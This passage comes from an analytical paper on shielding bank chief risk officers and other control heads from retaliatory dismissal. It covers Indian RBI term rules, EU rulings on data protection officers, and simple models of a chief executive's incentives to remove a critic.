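Federal banking agencies can pay rewards under 12 U.S.C. 1831k, but only up to a quarter of the money recovered or $100,000, whichever is less. That is too little to persuade a senior officer to risk a career. SVB paid its departing CRO more than $400,000 in severance alone.

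### Supervisory secrets and legal advice

An officer can discuss an examiner's findings with the agency that made them, because US agencies treat confidential supervisory information as their own property. But she generally needs the agency's permission to give the findings to a journalist or use them in a lawsuit, and even showing them to her personal lawyer may be a breach. If she was dismissed for defending an examiner's criticism, her best evidence may be a letter that she cannot produce in court without the agency's permission. Agencies could help by ruling quickly on dismissed officers' requests for permission.

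EU law also protects the head of risk by binding supervisors' staff to professional secrecy, so an examiner may not repeat her remarks to a newspaper or a rival bank. It is harder to keep them from her chief executive, because the examiner's next questions may reveal what she said. An examiner who hears something sensitive should look for a second source before raising it with the bank.

Legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice confidential, belongs to the bank. A CRO who has read the general counsel's memo on a doubtful loan cannot waive privilege by herself, and the EU's whistleblower directive does not override it. She can still tell supervisors the underlying facts, such as the size of the loan and her own estimate of the loss. Copying a risk report to a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged, but a chief executive may try this, and a CRO without legal training may be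 afraid to disclose a report marked privileged.

In the US, a bank can give a privileged document to a federal banking agency and keep the privilege against everyone else, so it cannot refuse by arguing that its opponents in a lawsuit would automatically get the document too. An officer who is unsure whether to hand over a privileged memo can tell the examiner that it exists and let the agency request it from the bank.

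### Whether executives will stop confiding

A CRO learns much of what she knows informally. The head of lending might mention over lunch that a developer wants to borrow £400 million, which lets her object before anyone has promised the money. If he expects her to tell the examiner, he may not mention it until the deal is nearly done. The bank then loses an early check on its lending, and the CRO has less to report to the supervisor. The Basel Committee recognises a related danger and advises both sides to make sure that closer communication does not undermine their real or perceived independence.

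One answer is that the supervisor can already read the bank's files and question its executives, so keeping the loan from the CRO only delays its discovery. The objection also overstates how much internal auditors depend on goodwill. They should have unconditional access to the bank's records, including the minutes of every decision-making body, and senior management should tell them about new projects early. But a CRO who takes part in business decisions has more to lose if colleagues stop sharing information.

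Erhart's case offers a little evidence. After he put his concerns in writing, he received a worse appraisal that advised him to rely less on e-mail. He was also asked to remove a negative finding from an audit report because it might come out in a class action. If his account is right, managers at BofI were wary of written criticism for reasons unrelated to private meetings between auditors and examiners. One bank's case tells us little about how executives at a better-run bank would behave.

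The objection is strongest against a broad duty to report, because an executive cannot know which remark will trigger a report, and weakest against regular meetings, which executives can get used to, as they do to visits from the outside auditor. The officer can help by telling the chief executive beforehand what she plans to raise, unless the concern is about the chief executive or a warning would give somebody time to destroy evidence.

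Examiners and officers can also trust each other too much. If examiners cut back their own testing because they like the head of audit, both may miss the same problem. The Basel Committee therefore wants supervisors to be able to challenge the auditors' work however highly they rate it. Private access does not guarantee that supervisors will support the officer. SVB's supervisors, for example, agreed with the bank that its CRO should go.

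## Fixed terms and limits on the grounds for dismissal

Fixed terms and limits on the grounds for dismissal make some removals of a CRO unlawful even if every director votes for them. Requirements to get board approval, explain the removal to the supervisor and disclose it to the market affect how the bank decides and who finds out, but a bank can meet all of them and still dismiss its CRO for opposing a loan.

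A fixed term guarantees the officer a set period in office, such as three years. A limit on grounds restricts the reasons for which an employer may dismiss the officer. Legislators can list the permitted reasons, such as misconduct or incapacity, and make all others unlawful. Or they can forbid one reason, such as punishing the officer for doing her job, and let the employer dismiss her for any other.

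A fixed term gives little protection unless the grounds for dismissal are also limited. If a bank can end a three-year term whenever its board agrees, the officer has roughly the same protection as under a rule that only requires board approval for dismissal, except that her appointment also expires. India's rule on chief risk officers works like this, while its rule on heads of compliance comes closer to restricting the grounds.

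### India's fixed term for chief risk officers

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and banking supervisor, introduced fixed terms for CROs in April 2017. Under its *Risk Management Systems* (2017), a bank must appoint its CRO for a fixed term, and the board must approve both the appointment and any early transfer or removal. The bank must report an early transfer or removal to the central bank's supervision department, and a listed bank must also tell the stock exchanges about any change of CRO. The Reserve Bank later extended the fixed term and the board vote to non-bank lenders with assets of more than 50 billion rupees.

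The current rule is in the governance directions that the Reserve Bank of India issued in November 2025. It repeats the 2017 wording almost exactly and covers both state-owned and private banks. It sets no minimum term, so a bank that appointed its CRO for one year at a time would comply. It also lists no grounds for early removal, sets no deadline for the report to the central bank, and does not require the report to give reasons.

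The board has to vote to remove a CRO before her fixed term ends, but when the term ends, the bank can let her go without a vote or a report to the central bank. A permanent contract has no end date, so a bank that wants its CRO to leave has to remove her.

The term is still useful. The rule covers transfers, so a chief executive who wants to get rid of a CRO by posting her to a regional office must first ask the board. The term also makes an early departure easy to recognise. If an examiner knows that the CRO's term runs until 2028, a departure in 2026 needs explaining, even if the bank calls it a resignation.

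The directions may also make it harder to pay a CRO to resign, because they forbid private banks to pay severance beyond accrued benefits such as pensions, unless a statute requires it. If this ban covers CROs, the chief executive in the invented property-lending case could not have offered the CRO a year's pay to resign. But the ban appears among the pay rules for chief executives, full-time directors and staff who take material risks, and a separate guideline covers the pay of control staff, so a bank could argue that the ban does not apply to her.

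The directions are less helpful to a director who wants to look into a proposed removal. Under them, non-executive directors of private banks are not to involve themselves in transfers or employees' grievances, or to send for individual officers. A chief executive could quote this to a director who asks to hear the CRO before voting. The director could reply that a specific duty to vote on the removal must include finding out what the vote is about. If the CRO reports to the chief executive, the risk committee can also hear from the CRO directly, because it must meet the CRO every quarter without the chief executive.

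### Stronger rules for compliance, weaker ones for audit

India protects the head of compliance better. The Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance functions in banks and Role of Chief Compliance Officer (CCO)* (2020) set a minimum term of three years. A bank may transfer or remove the officer early "only in exceptional circumstances", with the board's explicit prior approval and after a transparent internal procedure. It must tell the central bank beforehand and give detailed reasons. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) replaced its older compliance instructions with new directions in July, but kept all these requirements.

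The phrase "exceptional circumstances" does limit the grounds for dismissal. A head of compliance regularly disagrees with the business side, so a bank would struggle to present one more disagreement as exceptional. But the directions do not define the phrase, and the board that wants the removal is also the first to judge whether the circumstances are exceptional. The central bank can question that judgment because it receives the reasons in advance. It also hears from the head of compliance, who must take part in quarterly discussions with the central bank or, if none takes place, meet one of its senior supervisors that quarter. The main weakness is that the directions set no minimum notice period, so a bank could notify the central bank and remove the officer on the same day.

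The head of internal audit has the least protection. Under the Reserve Bank of India's (2026) directions on internal audit, the officer should serve for a reasonably long period, "preferably for a minimum of three years". Banks whose audit function consists of career auditors are exempt from this. The directions contain no rule on early removal.

| India, rules in force | CRO | Head of compliance | Head of internal audit |
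|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Fixed, with no minimum length | At least three years | Preferably at least three years |
| Early removal | Board approval | Exceptional circumstances and prior board approval | No rule in the directions |
| Central bank | Report of the early removal | Notice beforehand, with reasons | No rule in the directions |
| Stock exchanges | Any change of CRO at a listed bank | No rule in the directions | No rule in the directions |

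There is no obvious reason why the officer who checks compliance with rules should be better protected from dismissal than the one who warns that the bank may lose its capital. The protections probably differ because the central bank wrote the rules for the two roles separately, as the Basel Committee did with its own.

A draft that the Reserve Bank of India (2026) published in June would put the CRO and the heads of compliance and internal audit under one set of rules. Each would "ordinarily" serve at least three years, and a bank would need board approval to remove any of them early. The bank would have to give the central bank at least five working days' notice before a head of compliance or internal audit left early. It would have to report a CRO's early departure, with reasons, only within five working days afterwards, so the central bank might still learn of it too late to intervene.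 Branches of foreign banks could deviate from these rules if they gave a reasonable explanation and the central bank approved it beforehand.

The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) draft would help CROs and heads of audit, but it has no "exceptional circumstances" test. If it replaced the present rule on compliance, the head of compliance would lose the only limit in the Indian rules on the grounds for dismissal. The draft also drops the duty to tell the stock exchanges about a new CRO, although listed banks may still have to announce the change under the securities regulator's rules. The Reserve Bank took comments until 9 July and proposed that the new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

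### Data protection officers in the EU

Courts have tested limits on the grounds for dismissal most thoroughly for data protection officers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many companies and public bodies to appoint one, who monitors how they handle personal data and advises them on the law. The officer may have to tell managers that a profitable use of customer data is illegal, and so needs protection from them for much the same reason as a CRO.

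Article 38(3) forbids an employer to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing these tasks. The ban on penalties also covers lesser punishments, such as a pay cut. But the article forbids only this one reason, so an employer that dismisses the officer to save money does not breach it, provided that is the true reason.

Germany goes further by allowing a company that is legally required to have a data protection officer to remove the officer from the post only for "just cause", which in German employment law means something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The company also needs just cause to end the officer's employment, both while the officer holds the post and for a year afterwards. Two German employers argued that national law could not be stricter than the GDPR, and both disputes reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

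The earlier ruling is the CJEU's *Case C-534/20* (2022), known as Leistritz after the company. Leistritz employed a woman as both head of its legal team and data protection officer. In July 2018, less than six months after appointing her data protection officer, it gave her ordinary notice because it was reorganising and had decided to outsource both legal advice and data protection. The notice was invalid under German law, whether or not Leistritz disliked her advice, because a reorganisation is not just cause. Under Article 38(3) alone, she would have had to argue that the reorganisation was a pretext.

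The Court ruled that Germany could keep its stricter rule. Article 38(3) protects the officer's independence in doing the job but does not regulate the whole employment relationship, and member states may give employees more protection than the EU does. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* explains that the EU has no comprehensive power to legislate on dismissal.

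The Court also limited national protection, which may not undermine the aims of the GDPR. The law firm Wiggin notes that such protection would undermine them if it prevented an employer from dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or no longer did the job as the GDPR requires. Within that limit, a country may protect a competent officer from dismissal in a reorganisation.

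The CJEU's *Case C-453/21* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who lost that post but remained an employee. The officer, called FC in the judgment, chaired the works council, the body that represents employees, at the chip manufacturer X-FAB Dresden. In June 2015 X-FAB and other companies in its group each appointed him data protection officer, according to Matheson's *Two hats many clashes*. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's state data protection authority. When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, X-FAB repeated the removal as a precaution, according to JD Supra's *CJEU rules on dismissal of DPOs*. It argued that his two roles conflicted.

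The Court again accepted the German rule, this time for removal from the post, and gave the same answer that day in a parallel case, according to Mondaq's *Dismissal of the data protection officer from office*. But it added that the protection may not keep in place an officer who cannot act independently because of a conflict of interests. A conflict exists if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the employer processes personal data, since he would then be checking his own decisions. The Court left the German judges to decide whether FC's work on the council created such a conflict. Germany's Federal Labour Court later held that chairing a works council is incompatible with the post, according to Buse's *Works council chairperson as the data protection officer*, and FC lost.

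In X-FAB, the regulator wanted the officer removed, but the law limiting the grounds for dismissal slowed the removal. Any list of permitted grounds for bank CROs would need to let a bank dismiss its CRO when its supervisor finds the CRO unsuitable.

The case also shows how an employer could get round the protection by giving an officer a second job and later removing the officer because the two jobs conflict. Nothing suggests that X-FAB planned this, but it had accepted the combination for two and a half years. A bank that made its CRO responsible for a lending business could later use the same argument. India prevents this for CROs by forbidding banks to give them any other function.

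### Who has to prove the reason

The two kinds of limit lead to very different trials. Suppose the CRO who opposed the property loans sues under a rule like Article 38(3), and the bank replies that it removed her for being a poor manager. Under the ordinary approach, she has to show that her opposition to the loans was the real reason, and the best evidence is in e-mails and conversations that she was not part of. If the chief executive wrote only that she was "not commercial enough", a court could read the phrase as a complaint about either her warnings or her manner.

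If dismissal is limited to listed grounds, the bank has to prove that one of them applies. It would need evidence of misconduct or incapacity, and a complaint that the officer is "not commercial enough" would not qualify. The court does not have to decide the chief executive's motive, which makes the trial shorter and the result easier to predict. German law also requires an employer to act within two weeks of learning the facts it relies on, which would suit banks too. The deadline stops an employer from holding back an old expenses claim until it wants to remove the officer for another reason.

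An intermediate solution is to shift the burden of proof to the employer partway through the case, as the EU and US whistleblower laws do. Legislators who think a list of grounds is too rigid for CROs could instead forbid banks to dismiss them for giving a risk warning. If a bank removed a CRO within, say, a year of a written warning to the board, the warning would be presumed to be the reason unless the bank proved otherwise.

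EU law on outside auditors combines the two kinds of limit. Under the Statutory Audit Directive of 2006, a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include differences of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedures. A similar rule for CROs would let a bank dismiss its CRO on any serious ground except a disagreement about the size of a risk.

### Reinstatement and damages

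A court that finds a removal unlawful can either treat it as having no effect or let it stand and order the employer to pay. In Germany an invalid dismissal leaves the employment in place. FC therefore asked the courts to declare that his removal was ineffective and that he was still the data protection officer, according to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*, and did not ask for money.

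Damages protect the officer's income but do little for the bank's depositors. Suppose a CRO earns £800,000 a year and the bank breaks her contract with nine months of her term left. She loses at most £600,000 in salary, and a court will usually deduct what she earns, or could reasonably have earned, in another job. At a margin of 1 percent, the extra £3 billion of property loans earns the bank £30 million in the first year. The damages are small by comparison and the bank pays them, so they are unlikely to deter a chief executive who wants those loans.

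Reinstatement takes away that option, but few colleagues will confide in a CRO whom the chief executive has tried to dismiss. For this reason, courts in Britain and elsewhere are reluctant to force an employer and a senior employee to work together. Reinstatement also comes late. Leistritz gave notice in July 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until June 2022. By the time a CRO returned after four years, the loans would have been made and might already be in default.

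An officer most needs a quick temporary order. British whistleblowers can apply for one within seven days of dismissal. If a tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to reinstate them or, if the employer refuses, to keep paying them until the full hearing. For a CRO, a court or supervisor could instead freeze the disputed decision, so that the bank may replace her but may not raise the lending limit until somebody independent has read her paper. This would remove much of the reason for dismissing her without forcing her and the bank to keep working together.

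The Indian directions provide none of these remedies. They bind banks, and the central bank can act against a bank that ignores them, but they do not give the officer a claim or state whether an unapproved removal is void.

### The weak officer who cannot be replaced

The main objection to fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal is that they protect bad officers as well as good ones. A CRO can be honest and hard-working but lack the experience the job requires. Both Silicon Valley Bank and its supervisors found the bank's CRO too inexperienced. If she had been one year into a five-year term that the bank could end only for misconduct, the bank would have had to wait four years or pay her to leave.

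This objection is stronger against limited grounds than against board approval, and stronger for CROs than for data protection officers. Much of a CRO's work is judgment about uncertain losses, and poor judgment is hard to prove to a court before the losses arrive.

Defenders can reply that the grounds need not be limited to misconduct. The CJEU holds that national law must allow dismissal for lack of professional ability, and a rule for banks could do the same. A chief executive could then call any unwelcome CRO incompetent, so the rule would have to specify what counts as proof. It could require, for example, two poor appraisals by the board's risk committee, at least one from before the dispute. India already requires the board or its audit committee to review the appraisal of the head of compliance, so the chief executive does not control that record alone.

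The length of the term also limits the damage from a bad appointment. With a three-year term, a bank that discovers after a year that it chose badly has to wait at most two more years. Meanwhile, it can appoint a strong deputy or have the risk committee check the CRO's work. Two years is still a long time in a crisis, so a rule should let the supervisor agree to an earlier removal if the bank makes a convincing case. That would give the supervisor a veto over some removals, with the awkwardness that Bahrain's banks complained about in 2014, but only where the bank asked for an exception.

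India's central bank limits non-executive directors of private banks to eight years, and chief executives generally to 15, to prevent them from staying too long. For heads of control functions, it is concerned that they may serve too briefly, so it sets minimum terms without a maximum. A chief executive who served the full 15 years could outlast five heads of compliance on three-year terms, and would have had some influence over whether each of them stayed.

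### The renewal decision

That influence is the second drawback of a fixed term. The CRO in the invented case was two years into the job when the dispute began in January. On a three-year term she would have been safe until the following January, well after the board's July vote on the lending limit. But she would have spent the whole dispute knowing that the bank would soon decide whether to keep her. A chief executive can put pressure on a CRO in that position without threatening her, by leaving her contract off the agenda.

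An officer on a permanent contract never has to seek renewal. Short renewable terms may therefore give less independence than no term, especially if the bank can decline to renew without a vote or an explanation. The easiest correction is to treat a refusal to renew as a removal. The non-executive directors would have to decide on renewal at least six months before the term ends and, if they refuse, tell the supervisor why. India's draft would require a bank to report the reappointment of any of the three heads, but its wording on departures mostly concerns early departures.

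A single long term removes the pressure to win reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot serve again, so they have no reason to please the governments that appoint them in the hope of a second term. But a bank would have to part with an excellent CRO on a fixed date. The temptation to please could also remain, though weaker, because a CRO in her last year needs another job and may want a good reference or a well-paid post in one of the businesses she has been checking. A ban on moving into the bank's own business lines for a year or two would reduce the temptation of such a post.

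### Rotating auditors

Guaranteeing the head of audit a long term also seems to contradict standard advice about auditors. The Basel Committee considers it good practice to rotate internal audit staff periodically, because someone who checks the same department for years may stop noticing its faults or become friends with its managers.

The conflict is smaller than it appears, because the Committee's advice concerns moves within the audit department. A head who stays for five years can still assign a new auditor to the trading desk every two years. India's central bank is concerned that audit staff leave too soon, so it requires boards to set a minimum period of service for them, except where auditors spend their whole career in the function.

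The head of the function can still become too close to the executives, and a maximum term addresses that without weakening the minimum. The UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors prefers a softer method. Under its code of practice, the audit committee should discuss every year whether a head of internal audit who has served for seven years is still independent and objective. A bank could combine this with a guaranteed first term of three to five years. The officer would then have the firmest protection early on, when she knows the fewest directors and a chief executive can most easily describe her as a bad appointment.

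## How the rules change an executive's decision to dismiss

A chief executive who tries to dismiss a CRO expects to gain something, such as a lending programme the CRO would have opposed, but the board may refuse or the supervisor may impose a penalty. A small model can show how the rules interact and alter that calculation. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates for real banks.

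Suppose the removal is worth G to the chief executive. The board blocks it with probability q, and a refusal costs the chief executive K in lost standing. If the removal goes ahead, the supervisor detects the bad motive with probability s and imposes a loss of L, for example by banning the chief executive from banking. The expected gain from attempting the removal is:

(1 − q)(G − sL) − qK

An executive benefits on average from trying to dismiss the head of a risk function if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss from a refusal by the board. The expected gain is what the executive gains from the removal minus the expected penalty, multiplied by the probability that the board allows the removal.

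Suppose G is 10, L is 40 and K is 5. At a bank with no board vote (q = 0) and no duty to notify, the supervisor might detect one bad motive in ten (s = 0.1). The expected penalty is then 4 and the expected net gain is 6, so the dismissal is worthwhile for the chief executive. If a notice with reasons raises s to 0.4, the expected penalty rises to 16 and the net gain falls to −6. The chief executive is deterred only once s passes 0.25, so a notice that raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 would not change the decision.

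If the regulator is not notified, an executive who tries to dismiss the head of risk can expect to gain 4.9 when a loyal board blocks one removal in ten, but to lose 1.7 when an independent board blocks seven in ten.

| Rules in place | q | s | L | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board vote, no notice | 0 | 0.1 | 40 | 6 |
| Notice, active supervisor | 0 | 0.4 | 40 | −6 |
| Notice, passive supervisor | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
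| Loyal board, no notice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 4.9 |
| Independent board, no notice | 0.7 | 0.1 | 40 | −1.7 |
| Mixed board, no notice | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Weak notice, no board vote | 0 | 0.2 | 40 | 2 |
| Mixed board and weak notice | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 | −0.1 |

### Which rules need each other

Notice is useless unless the supervisor acts on it. With a passive supervisor, the bad motive comes to light four times as often but the chief executive loses only a quarter as much when it does, so the gain is 6 again. Conversely, if the supervisor detects only one bad motive in a hundred, L would have to exceed 1,000 to deter anyone. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) reaches the same result for managers in Britain's National Health Service who must decide whether to investigate a report. Legal liability affects them only in proportion to the chance of exposure,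 so where exposure is unlikely, no feasible increase in liability changes what they do.

An independent board can deter the chief executive without the supervisor's help, so the two protections are partly substitutes. Their effects can also combine, as in the last three rows of the table, where a mixed board and a weak notice are together just enough to deter the chief executive, though neither is enough alone.

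A board vote can also backfire if the supervisor takes it as reassurance. Suppose an examiner asks fewer questions after seeing that the directors approved a removal, and s drops from 0.4 to 0.2. With a loyal board, the expected gain is then 1.3, whereas with notice but no vote it would be −6. A supervisor should therefore give little weight to a vote unless the minutes show that the directors heard the CRO.

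Private access raises s, because the supervisor has the CRO's own account, but it also reduces G. If the CRO has already given an examiner her loss estimate, dismissing her no longer keeps it from the supervisor. If that cuts G from 10 to 3, dismissing her would leave the chief executive worse off by 1, even with no board vote and no notice.

The executive still gains 6 by pressing the officer to resign, which needs no vote, but loses 1.7 by attempting a formal dismissal before an independent board. Making the vote stricter for dismissals alone would therefore lead to more resignations and leave the officer no safer.

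### When the dismissal is justified

Now suppose the CRO is bad at the job. The supervisor asks why she left, finds no bad motive and imposes no penalty, so L is near zero. With notice and no board vote, the expected gain from dismissing her is the full 10. If the supervisor wrongly suspected a bad motive in one case out of 20 and imposed the full penalty, the expected gain would still be 8. Notice therefore stops the badly motivated dismissal while hardly hindering the justified one, provided the supervisor can usually tell them apart.

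A fixed term that the bank can end only for misconduct hinders both bad and justified removals. Suppose it blocks nine in ten attempts at either, and the bank does not have to notify the regulator. The chief executive's payoff is then −3.9 from the bad removal and −3.5 from the justified one, so he or she attempts neither. The fixed term is useful where the board is loyal to the chief executive and the supervisor is passive, because nothing else protects the officer. It is a poor trade-off where the board and supervisor do their jobs.

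Job security may also affect how hard the officer works. In a model by Ting (2008), an employee's effort determines the quality of a project, and a manager decides whether to approve it and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can reveal the project's quality to a politician, who may overrule the manager. Protecting the employee can give the politician better information but make it harder for the manager to get the employee to work hard. Whether the politician benefits depends on what the manager wants. A supervisor similarly wants a CRO who is safe enough to speak up but still has a reason to work carefully.

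### Assumptions that carry the result

The formula treats L as a loss that the chief executive suffers personally and immediately. But a fine on the bank may cost the chief executive very little, and an investigation can take years. Ercole's model discounts a future penalty for each period of delay, and the same adjustment applies here. If the chief executive gives a loss next year 80 percent of the weight of the same loss this year, a penalty of 40 that arrives in three years counts as about 20. With s at 0.4, the chief executive again gains from the dismissal, by 1.8. A chief executive who plans to retire before the investigation ends would discount the penalty even more.

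G is not fixed either, and it probably rises in a boom, just when warnings matter most. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that compete to seize trading opportunities first. Careful risk management is a bigger disadvantage when time is short, and each firm that abandons it puts more time pressure on the others. All the firms may then end up worse off even though each acts rationally. If such a race doubled G to 20, the executive would have an expected gain of 4 from the dismissal even if an active supervisor had to be notified. Protecting one bank's CRO does not stop the race, so there is a case for applying the rules to all competing banks at once.

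The threat of a penalty deters a chief executive only if they also know that their motive is bad. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models collective delusion, in which leaders' denial of bad news spreads down through a hierarchy. A chief executive who sincerely believes that property prices cannot fall will see the CRO as incompetent, expect the supervisor to agree, and ignore the threat. A board vote can still stop the removal, because it doesn't depend on deterrence.

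### False alarms and predictable investigations

An officer may also raise an alarm because she expects to be dismissed. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) includes this possibility in a model of an employer, an employee and a prosecutor. The employer may break the rules, the employee may report it, and the prosecutor decides whether to pay for an investigation without knowing if the report is true. Some employees are less productive than their likely replacements, so the employer has an ordinary business reason to dismiss them.

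In the model, if any plausible report protects an employee from dismissal, unproductive employees will report even an innocent employer, which makes reports a weaker sign of wrongdoing. Employers still behave somewhat better in the model, but they did not in the economists' laboratory test, where participants playing prosecutors investigated 65 percent of reports, compared with 93 percent without protection. If s fell in the same proportion, from 0.4 to 0.28, the chief executive's expected loss would fall from 6 to about 1.

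Mechtenberg and colleagues also consider granting protection only if an investigation confirms the misconduct, which removes the incentive for false reports. This would suit an auditor who reports a forged invoice better than a CRO who warns that property prices may fall, since nobody can confirm her warning until the damage is done. But false alarms should do less harm to a rule that covers only a few senior posts. A bank has only one CRO, and a supervisor who meets her regularly can learn how reliable she is, which a prosecutor who receives reports from strangers cannot do.

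A supervisor that responds too reliably can also discourage reporting. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. When the authority acts on every message and only on messages, any intervention shows the wrongdoer that someone informed, so the threat keeps potential informants silent.

Suppose chief risk officers (CROs) call the examiner in 20 of 100 disputes. If the examiner investigates only those 20, every chief executive under investigation knows that the CRO called. If the examiner also investigates 24 of the 80 disputes without a call, a chief executive who blames the CRO will be right only about 45 percent of the time. The extra investigations take staff time and may find nothing, but they make it safer for a CRO to call.

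### How an independent risk manager influences a trader

Keeping a critic in office matters only if the critic can influence what the bank does. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, study that influence in a model with a trader and a risk manager. The model does not allow dismissal, so it isolates what an independent risk manager contributes while in the post.

The trader chooses between two investments with the same average return, one riskier than the other. She shares in profits but not in losses, so she tends to prefer the riskier one even when public information suggests the safer one is more likely to succeed. The risk manager then learns how costly it would be to tie up the bank's capital, and approves the investment only if his expected reward from its success exceeds that cost. He is therefore more likely to refuse an investment that public information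 suggests is less likely to succeed.

The trader anticipates this. When the information favours the safer investment, she chooses it if:

p × (chance of approval, safe) × (bonus, safe) > (1 − p) × (chance of approval, risky) × (bonus, risky)

Suppose p, the probability that the information is right, is 0.7. Suppose also that the risk manager earns the same whether a safe or a risky investment succeeds, and that he approves 70 percent of safe proposals and 30 percent of risky ones. The trader will then choose the safe investment unless the risky one pays her a bonus more than 5.4 times as large. If nobody could refuse her, 2.3 times would be enough, so the risk manager's power to refuse affects her choice even before he uses it.

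In Landier and colleagues' model, this influence fails if the trader's pay rises too steeply with profits, or if the risky investment becomes riskier and its possible bonus grows. It also weakens when the information is poor. For example, with p at 0.55 and approval rates of 55 and 45 percent, a risky bonus only 1.5 times as large is enough to tempt the trader.

If a risky success paid the risk manager twice as much as a safe one, he would approve 60 percent of the risky proposals, and the trader's threshold would drop from 5.4 to 2.7. A bank can therefore undermine its risk manager without threatening his job, by giving him a bonus that grows with the profits he is supposed to question.

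Career favours are a subtler problem. Suppose a trader's risky bonus is five times her safe one, just too little to tempt her, and the risk manager's reward for any success equals her safe bonus. She could offer him a better-paid job on the trading side if he approves the risky investment, at a cost to her of 0.6 of a safe bonus. His chance of approving it would rise from 30 to 90 percent, and the deal would be worth her while. A fixed term does not prevent this, because the risk manager leaves willingly, but a ban on such moves does.

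The economists also examine charging more for capital as a remedy when the information goes against an investment. In their model, a high enough charge always makes the trader choose correctly. The remedy is less effective when information is weak or market prices understate the risk, and some banks did not try it. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, acknowledged that it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for how they used it.

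The model is more convincing about traders, who usually have no authority over the risk manager, than about chief executives, who may be able to overrule the CRO.

### The officer who is protected but ignored

The risk manager in this model influences the trader only because he can refuse. No one in the model can overrule him, but that possibility is easy to add. If executives overturn half of his refusals, the bonus ratio needed to tempt the trader falls from 5.4 to 3.1. If they overturn 80 percent, it falls to 2.6, barely above the 2.3 that applies with no risk manager at all. A risk manager overruled that often would make almost no difference, even with a guaranteed ten-year term.

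Ercole finds a similar gap for whistleblowers. In that model, employment protection affects only the whistleblower's decision to speak. It does not change managers' reasons for rejecting the report or colleagues' reasons for not backing it, so it can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers accept. Similarly, a protected CRO may write franker papers that the bank ignores.

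A chief executive who can ignore the CRO also gains less from dismissing her. If G falls to 3 because the bank can approve the loans over her objection, a dismissal is no longer worth even a small risk of a penalty. A bank where the CRO has no influence may therefore never dismiss one, so a supervisor should not take long tenure as proof of independence.

The simplest correction is to make overruling the CRO as visible as dismissing her. Executives could still approve a loan she had refused, but the board's risk committee would have to agree, record its reasons and send them to the supervisor. Under this rule, the chief executive in the invented property-lending case could not have raised the limit by leaving the CRO in her post and moving her loss estimate to an appendix.

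This would slow some decisions, and disagreement can also weaken motivation. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, models an organization in which one person selects projects and another carries them out. If the second person has different preferences, the first has more reason to rely on objective information, but the second is less motivated to carry out projects they dislike. Such dissent is most worthwhile when information is useful and uncertainty is high. Both conditions hold for a large bank's lending, and a CRO who has no part in making the loans can oppose them without doing her own work any less well.

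## Evidence on whether protection works

The evidence on removal protection is mostly indirect. Researchers have measured how strong a bank's risk function is, whether the bank has a CRO, and how often executives put pressure on auditors. None of the studies below separates the effect of removal rules from that of the rest of a bank's governance. The nearest thing to a direct test occurred outside banking, when a US president dismissed 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice required by law.

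### Why a direct test is difficult

A direct test would compare how often similar banks with and without a removal rule removed an officer who had given an unwelcome warning. Regulators rarely create such comparison groups. The EU, for example, introduced board approval for removals in a 2013 directive that also set new capital buffers and limited bonuses, so any later change in banks' behaviour could have several causes.

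Removals made for bad reasons are also hard to count, because most look like ordinary resignations to outsiders and the supervisor's files are confidential. Dismissals that a rule prevents are even harder to count, because chief executives do not announce that they considered dismissing the CRO and decided against it.

There are also too few cases for even ten years of perfect data to settle whether a rule works. The OCC counted 38 banks under its guidelines. If each replaced its CRO every four years, nine or ten CROs would leave each year. Suppose two of those departures were punishment for a warning, and a new rule cut that to one. Researchers who could identify every case would count about ten in the five years before the rule and five in the five years after it. But if the rule had no effect and each of those 15 cases was equally likely to fall in either period, there would still be about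 a 15 percent chance that five or fewer fell in the second.

### Strong risk functions in the financial crisis

Economists have had more success with the broader question of whether banks with strong risk management take less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the companies' annual reports and other filings to build an index of the strength of each company's risk function from 1994 to 2009. The index reflects whether a company had an officer in charge of risk across the whole firm, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk. It does not measure how easily the company could dismiss the officer.

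The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days out of 250.

Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, earned more on their assets and gave shareholders better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. This held even when each company was compared only with itself over time, which removes the effect of any company characteristics that never change.

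A strong risk function may still result from a bank's caution rather than cause it. Directors who dislike risk will hire a powerful CRO and approve safer loans, and they might have approved the same loans without the CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk functions than the others from 1999 to 2009, and did not strengthen them any faster. Each bank therefore seems to have had a fairly fixed attitude to risk, since the worst-hit banks should have improved the most if banks learned from experience.

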